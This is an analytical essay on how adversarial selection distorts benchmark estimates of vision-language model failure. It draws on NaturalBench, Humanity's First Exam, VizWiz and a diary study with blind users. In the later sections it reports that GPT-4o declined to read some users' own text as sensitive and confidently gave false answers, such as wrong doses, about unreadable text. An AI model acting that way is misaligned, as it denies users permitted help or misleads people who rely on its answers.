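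For model B, the average of f is 0.2 and the average of f² is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.12, so it fails again 0.12 / 0.2, or 60 percent, of the time. One more run is enough to distinguish the three models, which an ordinary score can't do.

Researchers should leave the selection run out when they calculate accuracy. If they averaged both runs, model A would score 40 percent on its 200 selected questions, although its real accuracy on them is 80 percent. If they kept only the questions that model B failed three times in a row, about 104 would remain, including all 100 that it always fails.

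Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model might miscount the chairs in one photograph every time because of a reflection, yet count chairs well elsewhere. If researchers turn off the randomness in the model's output, reruns add little information because the answers are much the same. To find out whether the problem extends beyond one photograph or wording, researchers have to vary the photograph or the wording.

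### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that test set builders write such variants themselves. A contrast set is a group of examples very similar to one test example, usually with a different correct answer. A doctored adversarial example is almost the reverse, because the correct answer stays the same and the attacker tries to change the model's answer.

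In NLVR2, one of the ten data sets they used, a model must judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. One original sentence describes two similarly coloured chow dogs in similar poses, face to face in one image. The researchers made it false by changing "chow dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three", or "similarly" to "differently". In other variants, they kept the sentence and replaced a photograph. A model that recognised only that dogs were facing each other would probably miss most of these changes.

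The main measure for contrast sets, contrast consistency, is the share of sets in which a model gets every example right, including the original. LXMERT, which was later one of AVQA's target models, scored 76.4 percent on the original NLVR2 test and 61.1 percent on 994 altered examples. It got every example right in only 30.1 percent of the 479 sets. Random guessing would get all the answers right about one time in eight on a typical set of three true-or-false examples.

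The variants might have been harder, so the researchers tested themselves on four of the text data sets, and nobody answered examples they had written. On film reviews, they scored 94.3 percent on the originals and 93.9 percent on the variants. The largest drop was on a reading test, from 95.2 to 88.4 percent. They did not run this check on NLVR2, so some of LXMERT's drop could come from harder sentences or photographs.

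Gardner and colleagues wrote the variants without looking at a model's answers, because looking would have biased the variants towards that model's quirks. For most of the data sets, each variant took one to three minutes to write, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000. They described the method as having only "negative predictive power", meaning that a failure shows something is wrong, but success on a few variants can't prove that a model would handle all the others.

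Contrast sets started from ordinary test examples, but the method also suits questions that a model has already failed. If the model gets the original wrong and nearly all its variants right, something particular to the original probably caused the failure. If it does no better than guessing on the variants, it probably lacks the ability being tested. The original should not count towards the estimate of that ability, since researchers chose it because the model got it wrong.

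### Two images and two questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the idea to questions about photographs. For the earlier VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues paid workers to find a similar photograph that changed a question's answer. *NaturalBench* used models for most of this work.

1. They ran CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a caption fits an image, on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. They looked for two photographs that the models confused, giving at least one of them a higher score with the other's caption. This produced about 2,000 pairs.
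2. People removed about 800 pairs in which one caption could describe both photographs.
3. ChatGPT read the two captions and wrote questions with a different answer for each photograph.
4. Two people answered each question from the photograph, with "unanswerable" as an option. The builders kept it only if both chose the expected answer. They rejected "Is the motorcyclist wearing a red and white uniform?" because the answer was "yes" for both photographs.

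The builders repeated the process on DOCCI, another collection of captioned images. The English part of NaturalBench has 7,600 image-question pairs in 1,900 groups, each with two images and two questions. Chinese and Hindi questions bring the total to 10,000 pairs.

The builders describe these as natural adversarial samples, but they screened the photographs for failures in matching captions and did not discard questions that a question-answering model got right. Some bias may remain, because many of the models they tested use CLIP to process images and could make the same errors.

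Within a group, changing only the image or only the question changes the correct answer. A model that ignores the images answers each question the same way for both images, so it gets exactly one of the two right. It scores 50 percent on single answers but zero on whole groups. The table gives scores in percent.

| | Single answers | Both images for a question | Both questions for an image | All four |
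|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

The best of these models, o3, is from 2025, and later models have probably narrowed the gap. Wrong answer keys can't explain much of the gap, because a single wrong key is enough to fail a whole group, and people still passed 92.1 percent of the groups.

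On single answers, o3 was 11 points behind people, and on whole groups it was 37 points behind. Most of the difference arises because all four answers in a group must be right. If a model gets each answer right with probability 0.861, independently of the others, it gets all four right with probability 0.861⁴, or 55.0 percent, which is almost exactly o3's group score. That score is therefore not evidence of any inconsistency beyond what o3's single-answer errors would produce by chance. GPT-4o did slightly worse than the same calculation predicts (39.6 against 44.3 percent), as we would expect of a model that tends to repeat an answer when the image changes.

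Most of the models leaned towards "yes" on yes/no questions and "B" on multiple choice, and this habit accounts for many of the failures. *NaturalBench* also measured the probability each model assigned to the two possible answers, and moved the cut-off between them so that the model gave each answer twice per group. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5 to 75.6 percent. Part of the gain comes from an easier task, since a model that must give each answer twice would pass one group in six by guessing, up from one in sixteen. The rest suggests that GPT-4o often had the visual information it needed but was too inclined towards one answer.

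### How Humanity's First Exam chose its questions

Google's test of easy questions, Humanity's First Exam, combines close variants with repeated runs. To choose its categories, Kelly and colleagues collected social-media posts about models failing simple tasks, then expanded them into a pilot set of 500 questions. They sorted these questions by the narrow ability each one tests, such as counting objects or basic arithmetic, and wrote new questions for each of the 23 abilities. The finished test covers 20 of those abilities.

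Every family of questions grew from one "seed" question, which had to meet three conditions:

- It tested a single ability.
- At least one of five models gave at least one wrong answer in four runs. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.
- Reviewers judged that people could easily understand and solve it, and that a leading model's failure would look absurd. Kelly and colleagues call this last quality "shock value".

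Of the 321 suitable seeds found in May and June 2026, 136 made it into the finished test, each in a family with three variants. Of the resulting 544 questions, 316 use images and 228 use only text. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

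The failure rule is very weak, because each candidate had 20 chances to produce an error. If all five models answer a question correctly 98 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

A third of such questions would therefore pass, even though every model would still answer them correctly 98 percent of the time in later runs. One weak model could have the same effect: if four models never failed and the fifth was right 90 percent of the time, the question would pass 34 percent of the time. The five included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model built for speed, so a seed could have passed without fooling any of the strongest models.

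This helps explain why the five best of the 18 models tested answer 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Some of the five, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, are newer than the models used for screening, and this probably raised the scores further. The weak rule suited its purpose, which was to remove questions that models had already mastered, not to collect only those they usually fail.

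### From one right answer to sixteen

The exam uses four measures besides single-try accuracy. The first, pass@4, gives credit for a question if at least one of four runs is right. The second, written pass⁴, requires all four runs to be right. If p is the chance of a right answer on any one run, then

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴ and pass⁴ = p⁴

The other two measures apply to whole families. Family pass@4 counts a family if the model solves it in at least one of four runs. Family pass⁴ requires a right answer to all four questions in all four runs, or 16 right answers in total. The table shows how much the measures differ if p is the same for every question.

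| Right on one run | At least once in four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 19% |
| 98% | almost 100% | 92% | 72% |
| 99.5% | almost 100% | 98% | 92% |

The top five models all scored 100 percent on family pass@4 but averaged 85.8 percent on family pass⁴, ranging from 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Faisal also reports 73.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6 percent for the weakest of the 18 models. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two measures the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

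With only 136 families, sampling error matters. The 95 percent margin of error is up to 4.5 points for a score of 92.4 percent and up to 6.7 points for a score of 80.5 percent. The exam's own intervals come from repeatedly resampling whole families instead of single questions, as Rojas (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. This is the right method because a model that fails one question in a family is more likely to fail another.

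### Chance slips or lasting weaknesses?

A model with a 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly would get all 16 answers right in only 61 percent of families. The top five models averaged 85.8 percent, so their errors must have been concentrated in a small number of families.

GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers 2.2 percent of the time. All its errors fell in about ten families, 7.6 percent of the total, and it got about 29 percent of its answers there wrong, or four or five of every 16. A model that couldn't do those tasks at all would do much worse, and random slips would have been spread over many more families. Astra's average accuracy of 97.8 percent doesn't describe either group of families well, because it was almost perfectly reliable in most of them, while in a few it could do the task but often got it wrong.

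The concentration of errors also affects longer tasks. Rojas points out that a model with 96 to 98 percent accuracy can still fail most tasks with many steps, because small error rates add up. At 97 percent per step, a model would complete 23 steps without an error slightly less than half the time. This calculation is reasonable when the steps vary widely. If a job repeats one kind of step, such as counting the items on each of 23 shelves, the model is more likely either to get everything right or to make several errors. Someone relying on the average rate would then overestimate how many jobs contain an error and have no warning that some jobs go badly wrong.

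The exam's results don't show that the leading models are less reliable than people. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the finished set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. The top five models score higher on a single attempt. If people's mistakes were random slips, someone with 90.8 percent accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21 percent of the time. But people's mistakes may also be concentrated on certain questions, so a fair comparison would require asking the same people every question in a family several times, though they would remember their earlier answers.

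The human check has a similar rerun problem. A question passes if at least three of four raters answer it correctly, so one that a quarter of people get wrong would still have a 74 percent chance of passing. If the 90.8 percent figure comes from the same answers that decided which seeds to keep, new raters would therefore probably score slightly lower on those seeds.

### What the models got wrong

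Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. According to Rojas, 31 percent of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23 percent came from miscounting objects. Since 58 percent of the questions use images, the average image question produced at least about twice as many wrong answers as the average text question.

More reasoning before answering helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols, as we would expect if the mistake occurs when the model first processes the image. A model that perceives six mugs as five can reason correctly from the wrong number on every run. Repeated runs don't reveal such an error unless the model's perception varies, but a variant with a different number of mugs might.

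### What choosing for shock value does to the estimate

Reviewers picked questions partly because a failure would be surprising, which could have raised or lowered the 85.8 percent average. A failure looks most absurd on tasks that models nearly always get right, so choosing questions this way may raise scores. But the builders also took their categories from failures that people had found striking enough to share, so tasks known to cause failures are more common than in a random collection of easy questions. The requirement that some model had already failed also lowers scores, but only slightly because it was so weak.

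Choosing failures for their shock value also excludes some that matter. Few people would post online about a model that occasionally copies the wrong line from a table, because the mistake looks ordinary. The 85.8 percent score is an average over the chosen families, and scores on other easy tasks may be lower. It is therefore not a lower limit on reliability for easy tasks, although Kelly and colleagues describe the exam as measuring a "reliability floor".

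The builders could measure the effect of their choices by writing more families in the same categories, still requiring that people find the questions easy but dropping the failure and shock-value rules. If models passed 95 percent of the new families and 85.8 percent of the original ones, selection would have lowered the score by about nine points. The exam's public contest, which runs until 15 December 2026, will not provide this comparison because it offers its $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

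## When adversarial sets overstate or understate failure in real use

Even an unbiased collection of easy questions wouldn't measure how often people run into failures, because that depends on what they ask and what their photographs look like. One of the best records of both comes from blind people, who have used phone apps to ask questions about photographs for more than a decade.

### What people ask

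VizWiz was one of these apps. A user took a photograph and recorded a spoken question, and paid workers or volunteers answered it. In its first four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) turned 31,173 of these questions into a data set. They collected ten new answers to each, as in VQA, but also let the people answering mark an image as unsuitable or a question as unanswerable.

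For 28 percent of the photographs, at least two of the ten people called the image unsuitable, for instance because it was too blurred or completely dark. Others were clear but didn't show what the user was asking about, because the user couldn't check. For 28.6 percent of the questions, at least half of the answers were "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image".

The most common question in VizWiz was "What is this?" The table shows the percentage of each answer type in VizWiz and in three sets written by crowdworkers. The AVQA figures come from Li and colleagues.

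| Set | Yes/no | Number | Other | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 38.4 | 12.3 | 49.3 | counted under "other" |
| AdVQA, final | 23.2 | 35.7 | 41.1 | counted under "other" |
| AVQA | 11.4 | 28.9 | 59.7 | counted under "other" |
| VizWiz | 4.8 | 1.7 | 58.9 | 34.6 |

The 34.6 percent in the last row probably reflects a looser definition than the 28.6 percent above. Even among the answerable VizWiz questions, fewer than 3 percent had a number as the answer.

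Sighted people presumably ask different questions than blind people do. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) noted that no data set recorded sighted people's questions in a comparably natural setting, and guessed that they would mostly ask what they couldn't tell by looking. Someone who can see two cats, for example, has little reason to ask how many there are.

Conversations with AI models have since filled part of that gap. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) released 230,000 conversations collected between February and September 2024 on a website where anyone could try 45 models for free. Most of the questions required reading text in the image, and many were about homework, code or diagrams. In 30,000 of the conversations, users compared two anonymous models and could vote that both were bad. They did so for 11 percent of requests to describe an image,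 21 percent of questions that involved reading text and 31 percent of homework problems.

These percentages aren't error rates, because someone who needs help with homework may not recognise a wrong answer, and the votes leave out cases where only one of the two models failed. The site also offered both weak and strong models. Chou and colleagues think most of its users worked in science and engineering, and they acknowledge that medical questions and requests for visual assistance are underrepresented.

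### Errors in two weeks of daily use

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a diary study in which 20 blind and low-vision people each used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks between October and December 2024. The app described each photograph in one sentence, and the user could then ask questions about it. The study's error rates come from people checking the app's responses against the photographs.

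The app's descriptions contained nothing false in 91.8 percent of cases, but its answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Participants asked 626 questions, 549 of which the researchers judged answerable from the photograph. The app answered 56.6 percent of those 549 fully and correctly, and another 6.4 percent partly correctly. It gave false information for 22.2 percent and declined to answer 10.8 percent. The rest resulted in technical failures or replies that didn't address the question.

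If the 549 questions were independent, the 95 percent margin of error on the 22.2 percent figure would be about 3.5 percentage points. The true margin is wider because the questions came from only 20 people.

Requests to read text were the most common, at 28 percent of answerable questions. The app gave false information in 34.6 percent of these cases, and these errors made up 44 percent of all its false answers. Some errors were hard to notice and potentially dangerous, such as a wrong cooking time or a medicine dose of 100 milligrams instead of 200. Participants still rated their satisfaction at 4.1 out of 5 on average, so user ratings are a poor substitute for checking the answers.

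GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones probably do better. When the same team tested an app that used a captioning model from before chatbots, only 32 percent of its descriptions received the top accuracy rating, though the rating scale was slightly different.

### How adversarial scores overstate failure

A type of question adds to the overall error rate in proportion to how common it is:

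contribution to the error rate = share of questions × failure rate on them

Suppose counting questions make up 40 percent of a test set but 2 percent of the questions users ask, and a model fails half of them in both settings. Counting failures then add 20 percentage points to the error rate on the test and one point in real use. If the model fails 10 percent of all other questions, its total error rate is 26 percent on the test and 10.8 percent in real use.

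Questions with numeric answers made up 41.9 percent of the first version of AdVQA and 1.7 percent of VizWiz, although not all of these questions involve counting.

Even the one-point estimate may be too high. If builders kept the test's counting questions because they fooled a model, the 50 percent failure rate applies to unusually hard questions. If the model failed only 10 percent of the counting questions people ask in real use, those failures would add 0.2 points to its overall error rate.

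Some of the imbalance comes from workers repeating whatever succeeds. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that adversarial examples may overweight rare events and that annotators may concentrate on a few properties of a model. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by manually removing repetitive questions from each worker's submissions. The share of counting questions in AVQA still rose from round to round, probably because many workers found the same weakness independently.

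Spatial questions are also overrepresented in a more recent set, Blind-Spots-Bench, which Santelmo and colleagues built from students' attempts to find failures. They make up 53 of its 235 questions (23 percent), whereas only 21 of the 549 answerable questions in the diary study (4 percent) asked where something was. The categories aren't quite the same, since the students' questions include puzzles and requests for drawings, but this probably explains only part of the difference.

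Readers can also mistake a score on selected questions for an overall success rate, even when all the questions come from real users. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) started with 86,052 questions and images from nine Korean websites and ended with 653. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 48.0 percent on these. But one filtering step had removed the questions that three older models answered well, which were 87.6 percent of those that reached it.

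If GPT-5 would have scored 80 percent on the questions removed at that step, and the later steps made no difference, it would have scored about 76 percent on all the questions that reached that step. Choi and colleagues present their results as evidence of a gap between benchmarks and real-world deployment. Their questions are closer to real use than most, but the 48.0 percent isn't an estimate of how often GPT-5 would satisfy people who post on those sites.

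### What adversarial sets leave out

Other features of adversarial sets make models look more reliable than they are in use. AdVQA used COCO photographs, and AVQA used web pictures and film stills. Somebody thought most of these pictures were worth publishing, so the sets include few of the failed shots common in VizWiz.

Fairly recent models still make errors on poor photographs. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) shows pictures that blind and low-vision people took of household products, such as a can of chicken and corn chowder. The pictures are blurred, rotated or badly framed, but sighted people can recognise the products. None of the four models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, recognised them fully and accurately. These are chosen examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often poor photographs cause errors.

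Some builders now deliberately include bad pictures. For *CRAG-MM* (2025), a set based largely on photographs from smart glasses, its builders asked for 15 percent of those photographs to be dark, blurred, rotated, cut off or partly blocked. This improves coverage, but they chose the 15 percent without measuring how often people wearing such glasses take bad pictures.

Adversarial sets also exclude questions with no clear answer. Sheng and colleagues rejected questions that couldn't be answered from the photograph, and Li and colleagues asked for objective questions with exact answers. Real users often ask questions without a clear answer. In the diary study, 12 percent of questions were unanswerable, compared with more than a quarter in VizWiz. The share may be lower in the diary study because phone cameras have improved since VizWiz and because the initial description helped participants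 notice a bad photograph before asking about it.

When a photograph is too unclear to answer a question, the best reply is to say so. According to Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, GPT-4o instead gave confident-sounding answers about text that was impossible to read. A test without unanswerable questions would miss this failure. The study's figure of 22.2 percent also excludes these questions, so the share of all 626 questions that received a false answer may have been higher.

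Vague questions are another source of error. Choi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to rewrite each of their 653 questions to state what the user had left unsaid, and people checked the rewrites. The rewriting raised GPT-5's score from 48.0 to 57.6 percent and the small GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2 to 43.0 percent. Letting GPT-5 search the web with the original questions helped slightly less than rewriting them.

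However, the rewritten questions also contain information from the image. One user had asked whether there were more baby dragons "besides those 3", and the rewritten question names the game, Genshin Impact, and the character who sets the task. Some of the gain must come from telling the model what the picture shows, so the gain overstates the effect of vague wording alone.

There is less evidence about what workers miss by stopping early. In AdVQA, a worker's task ended with the first question that seemed to fool the model. A worker who found that the model miscounted the chairs in a picture had no reason to check whether it could also read the clock. Neither Sheng and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report what workers would have found by continuing with the same picture. The closest evidence is from Jain and colleagues, whose automatic questioner reused a few successful templates until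 it was also rewarded for new wording. A bonus for variety might also have led workers to ask more varied questions.

Each question in AdVQA and AVQA also stands alone, whereas participants in the diary study asked follow-up questions in 68 percent of entries. The app encouraged follow-ups by giving only a one-sentence description. In VisionArena, conversations with a chosen model averaged 1.5 turns, so at least half of them had only one turn.

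People asked follow-up questions about details that the description had left out, and those details are harder to get right. This, rather than dialogue itself, may explain why 22 percent of answers were false while 8 percent of descriptions had errors. Neither study measured how errors add up over a long task. One participant used the app to follow the cooking instructions for a stuffed turkey, where a single wrong temperature could spoil the result even if every other answer was correct.

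Failures that nobody thought to test for are the hardest to measure. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule, gives a rough idea of how often further searching will turn up new kinds of failure. If a team sorts 1,000 failures into kinds and finds 30 kinds that occur only once, about 3 percent of further failures will be of a new kind. This applies only if the team keeps searching the same way, so it can't cover failures that the team's search method would never find.

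Photographs from the web would probably not reveal the refusals seen in the diary study, because crowdworkers looking at COCO photographs aren't asking a model to read their own post. GPT-4o declined 28 of the 156 requests to read text, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. It was also inconsistent, since it read out one participant's letter in full, including details of his salary.

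Public data from real users has some of the same gaps. Users agreed to share 48,169 VizWiz questions, but Gurari and colleagues removed about 7,300 of them, mostly to protect privacy. The removed questions included pictures of faces, prescriptions and financial statements. In the diary study, 16.5 percent of entries contained sensitive content. VizWiz therefore probably underrepresents some of the documents that people most need a model to read correctly.

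### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Because an adversarial score may overstate or understate failure, it is hard to say what the score is for. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that collecting examples on which models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They were writing about text, but their argument applies equally to images. They want a benchmark to cover the full range of skills that a task requires, and adversarial collection can leave out skills that the target model already has. It can also give a higher score to a new model that makes different errors from the target model, even if it doesn't make fewer.

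AdVQA can't show that a later model has lost an ability that MoViE+MCAN had. Also, a second copy of MoViE+MCAN scored 16 points higher on AdVQA than the first, though it was no better on ordinary questions.

Defenders reply that researchers should use adversarial sets alongside ordinary ones. Li and colleagues call AVQA complementary to VQA v2 and recommend reporting both scores. Kiela and colleagues advise testing models on every earlier round and on any good fixed test set, just as programmers keep their old tests when they write new ones.

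This does solve the problem of missing skills, because a model that could no longer recognise colours would lose points on VQA v2 even if its AVQA score rose. An adversarial set can also help when models score so high on ordinary sets that further improvements are hard to detect. Bowman and Dahl point out that detecting an improvement from 98 to 98.1 percent takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80 to 81 percent.

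But a pair of scores may still reveal little about real use. Li and colleagues describe the questions in VQA v2 as naturally collected, although crowdworkers wrote them about COCO photographs. PaliGemma, a small Google model, for example, scored 86 percent on VQA v2, 50 percent on AdVQA, and only 23 percent on VizWiz, partly because training on VQA v2 doesn't teach a model to call a question unanswerable. But even if all of its credit on VizWiz came from answerable questions, it would have earned only about a third of the credit available on them.

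Another defence of adversarial sets is that they reveal rare failures, which can matter more than common ones. Suppose 0.5 percent of users' questions are about medicine doses, and a model fails 20 percent of these and 5 percent of all others. If each failure on a dose question does 100 times as much harm as any other failure, dose questions account for only 2 percent of failures but two thirds of the harm.

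The argument is sound, but it supports testing dangerous tasks, which adversarial collection doesn't automatically find. AdVQA's workers received the same bonus for any confirmed failure, and their most common questions included how many ears or fingers were visible. In the diary study, by contrast, wrong medicine doses came up during ordinary use of the app. Adversarial collection is more useful if builders direct it at a particular danger, as the organisers of Adversarial Nibbler did with unsafe pictures. Builders could, for example, ask people to look for failures only on medicine labels, and separately measure how often users photograph such labels.

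Bowman and Dahl also considered natural data insufficient. People decide what to ask a product based on what they think it can do, so its error rate can fall because they stop asking hard questions. In the diary study, the app gave false information in 34.6 percent of answers about text and about 17 percent of other answers. If disappointed users had cut their requests about text from 28 to 10 percent of the total, the overall rate of false answers would have dropped from 22 to 19 percent without any improvement in the model.

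Bowman, one of the two critics, went further in a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. He argued that an absolute score on such a set is meaningless, because builders could equally well keep only the questions that one competent person got wrong, and that person would score zero. The argument certainly holds for the score of whichever model or person the set targets. Targeting a model also makes comparisons with people harder to interpret, since nobody selected AdVQA's questions to fool people.

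Bowman also warned against "underclaiming", or making unjustified claims that models perform badly. He argued that companies might notice the exaggeration and ignore researchers' other concerns, and that the field might be slow to prepare for systems that work very well. Progress since then has made this warning look well founded.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Bowman and Dahl support contests in which people try to fool several known systems, to compare how hard each is to fool, alongside regular tests on an ordinary benchmark. Bowman suggests using adversarial collection to discover which skills to test, then paying careful workers to write a representative sample of questions about them.

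*HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions about visual tasks that people find easy. It argues that researchers should establish, independently of model performance, whether people can solve a task. Choosing questions this way keeps selection for model failure from inflating failure rates, but the rates still don't reflect how often each task comes up in daily life.

### Reading two scores together

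A model's score on an ordinary test set is a better starting point for estimating failure in real use than its adversarial score, because it estimates the overall failure rate for the source of the questions. If a model gets 3 percent of a random sample of users' questions wrong, it gets about 3 percent of all users' questions wrong, whatever it scores on an adversarial set such as AdVQA.

A model that scores high on both the ordinary and the adversarial set can answer typical questions from the source and most of those that fooled the older target model. It may still have other weaknesses, so the next step is to have people try to fool it. If the questions are public, the model may have trained on them, so its builders should also test it on a private set collected in the same way.

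If both scores are low, the model may be weak at the task, but the scoring may also be flawed. Evaluators can check how people score under the same rules and whether the model is set up to give answers in the expected form. The latter made a large difference to PaliGemma's scores.

The most common combination is a high ordinary score and a low adversarial one. For any model other than the target, this means that it shares many of the target's weaknesses. The questions it fails may point to a type that often goes wrong in use, and the ordinary score sets only a loose limit on how often:

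highest possible failure rate on a type = overall error rate / that type's share of questions

A model with an overall error rate of 3 percent could fail at most 30 percent of the questions of a type that makes up 10 percent of use, but it could fail every question of a type that makes up only 2 percent. To find the actual error rate on either type, researchers would need a random sample of users' questions of that type.

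Less often, a model scores low on an ordinary test set but high on an adversarial one. This suggests that it makes different mistakes from the model the adversarial set was built to fool, and that the set doesn't test for them. It would be wrong to call such a model robust on the basis of its adversarial score.

Readers can draw these conclusions only if the builders document how they made the set. The documentation should include:

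- the exact version and settings of the target model, the failure rule, and how many times the model tried each question
- where the photographs came from, what builders paid the writers for, and when a writer's task ended
- how many questions people submitted, claimed as failures, confirmed and kept
- the share of each question type before and after selection, and in real use if anyone has measured it
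- how many unclear or unanswerable questions the checkers removed, and how many wrong answer keys an audit found
- a random sample of the questions that the target answered correctly, with answer keys
- scores for people and for models that played no part in the collection, both on this set and on an ordinary set from the same source

Sheng and colleagues reported much of this for AdVQA. The main things they left out are the question types of all the submissions and a sample of the questions that MoViE+MCAN answered correctly.
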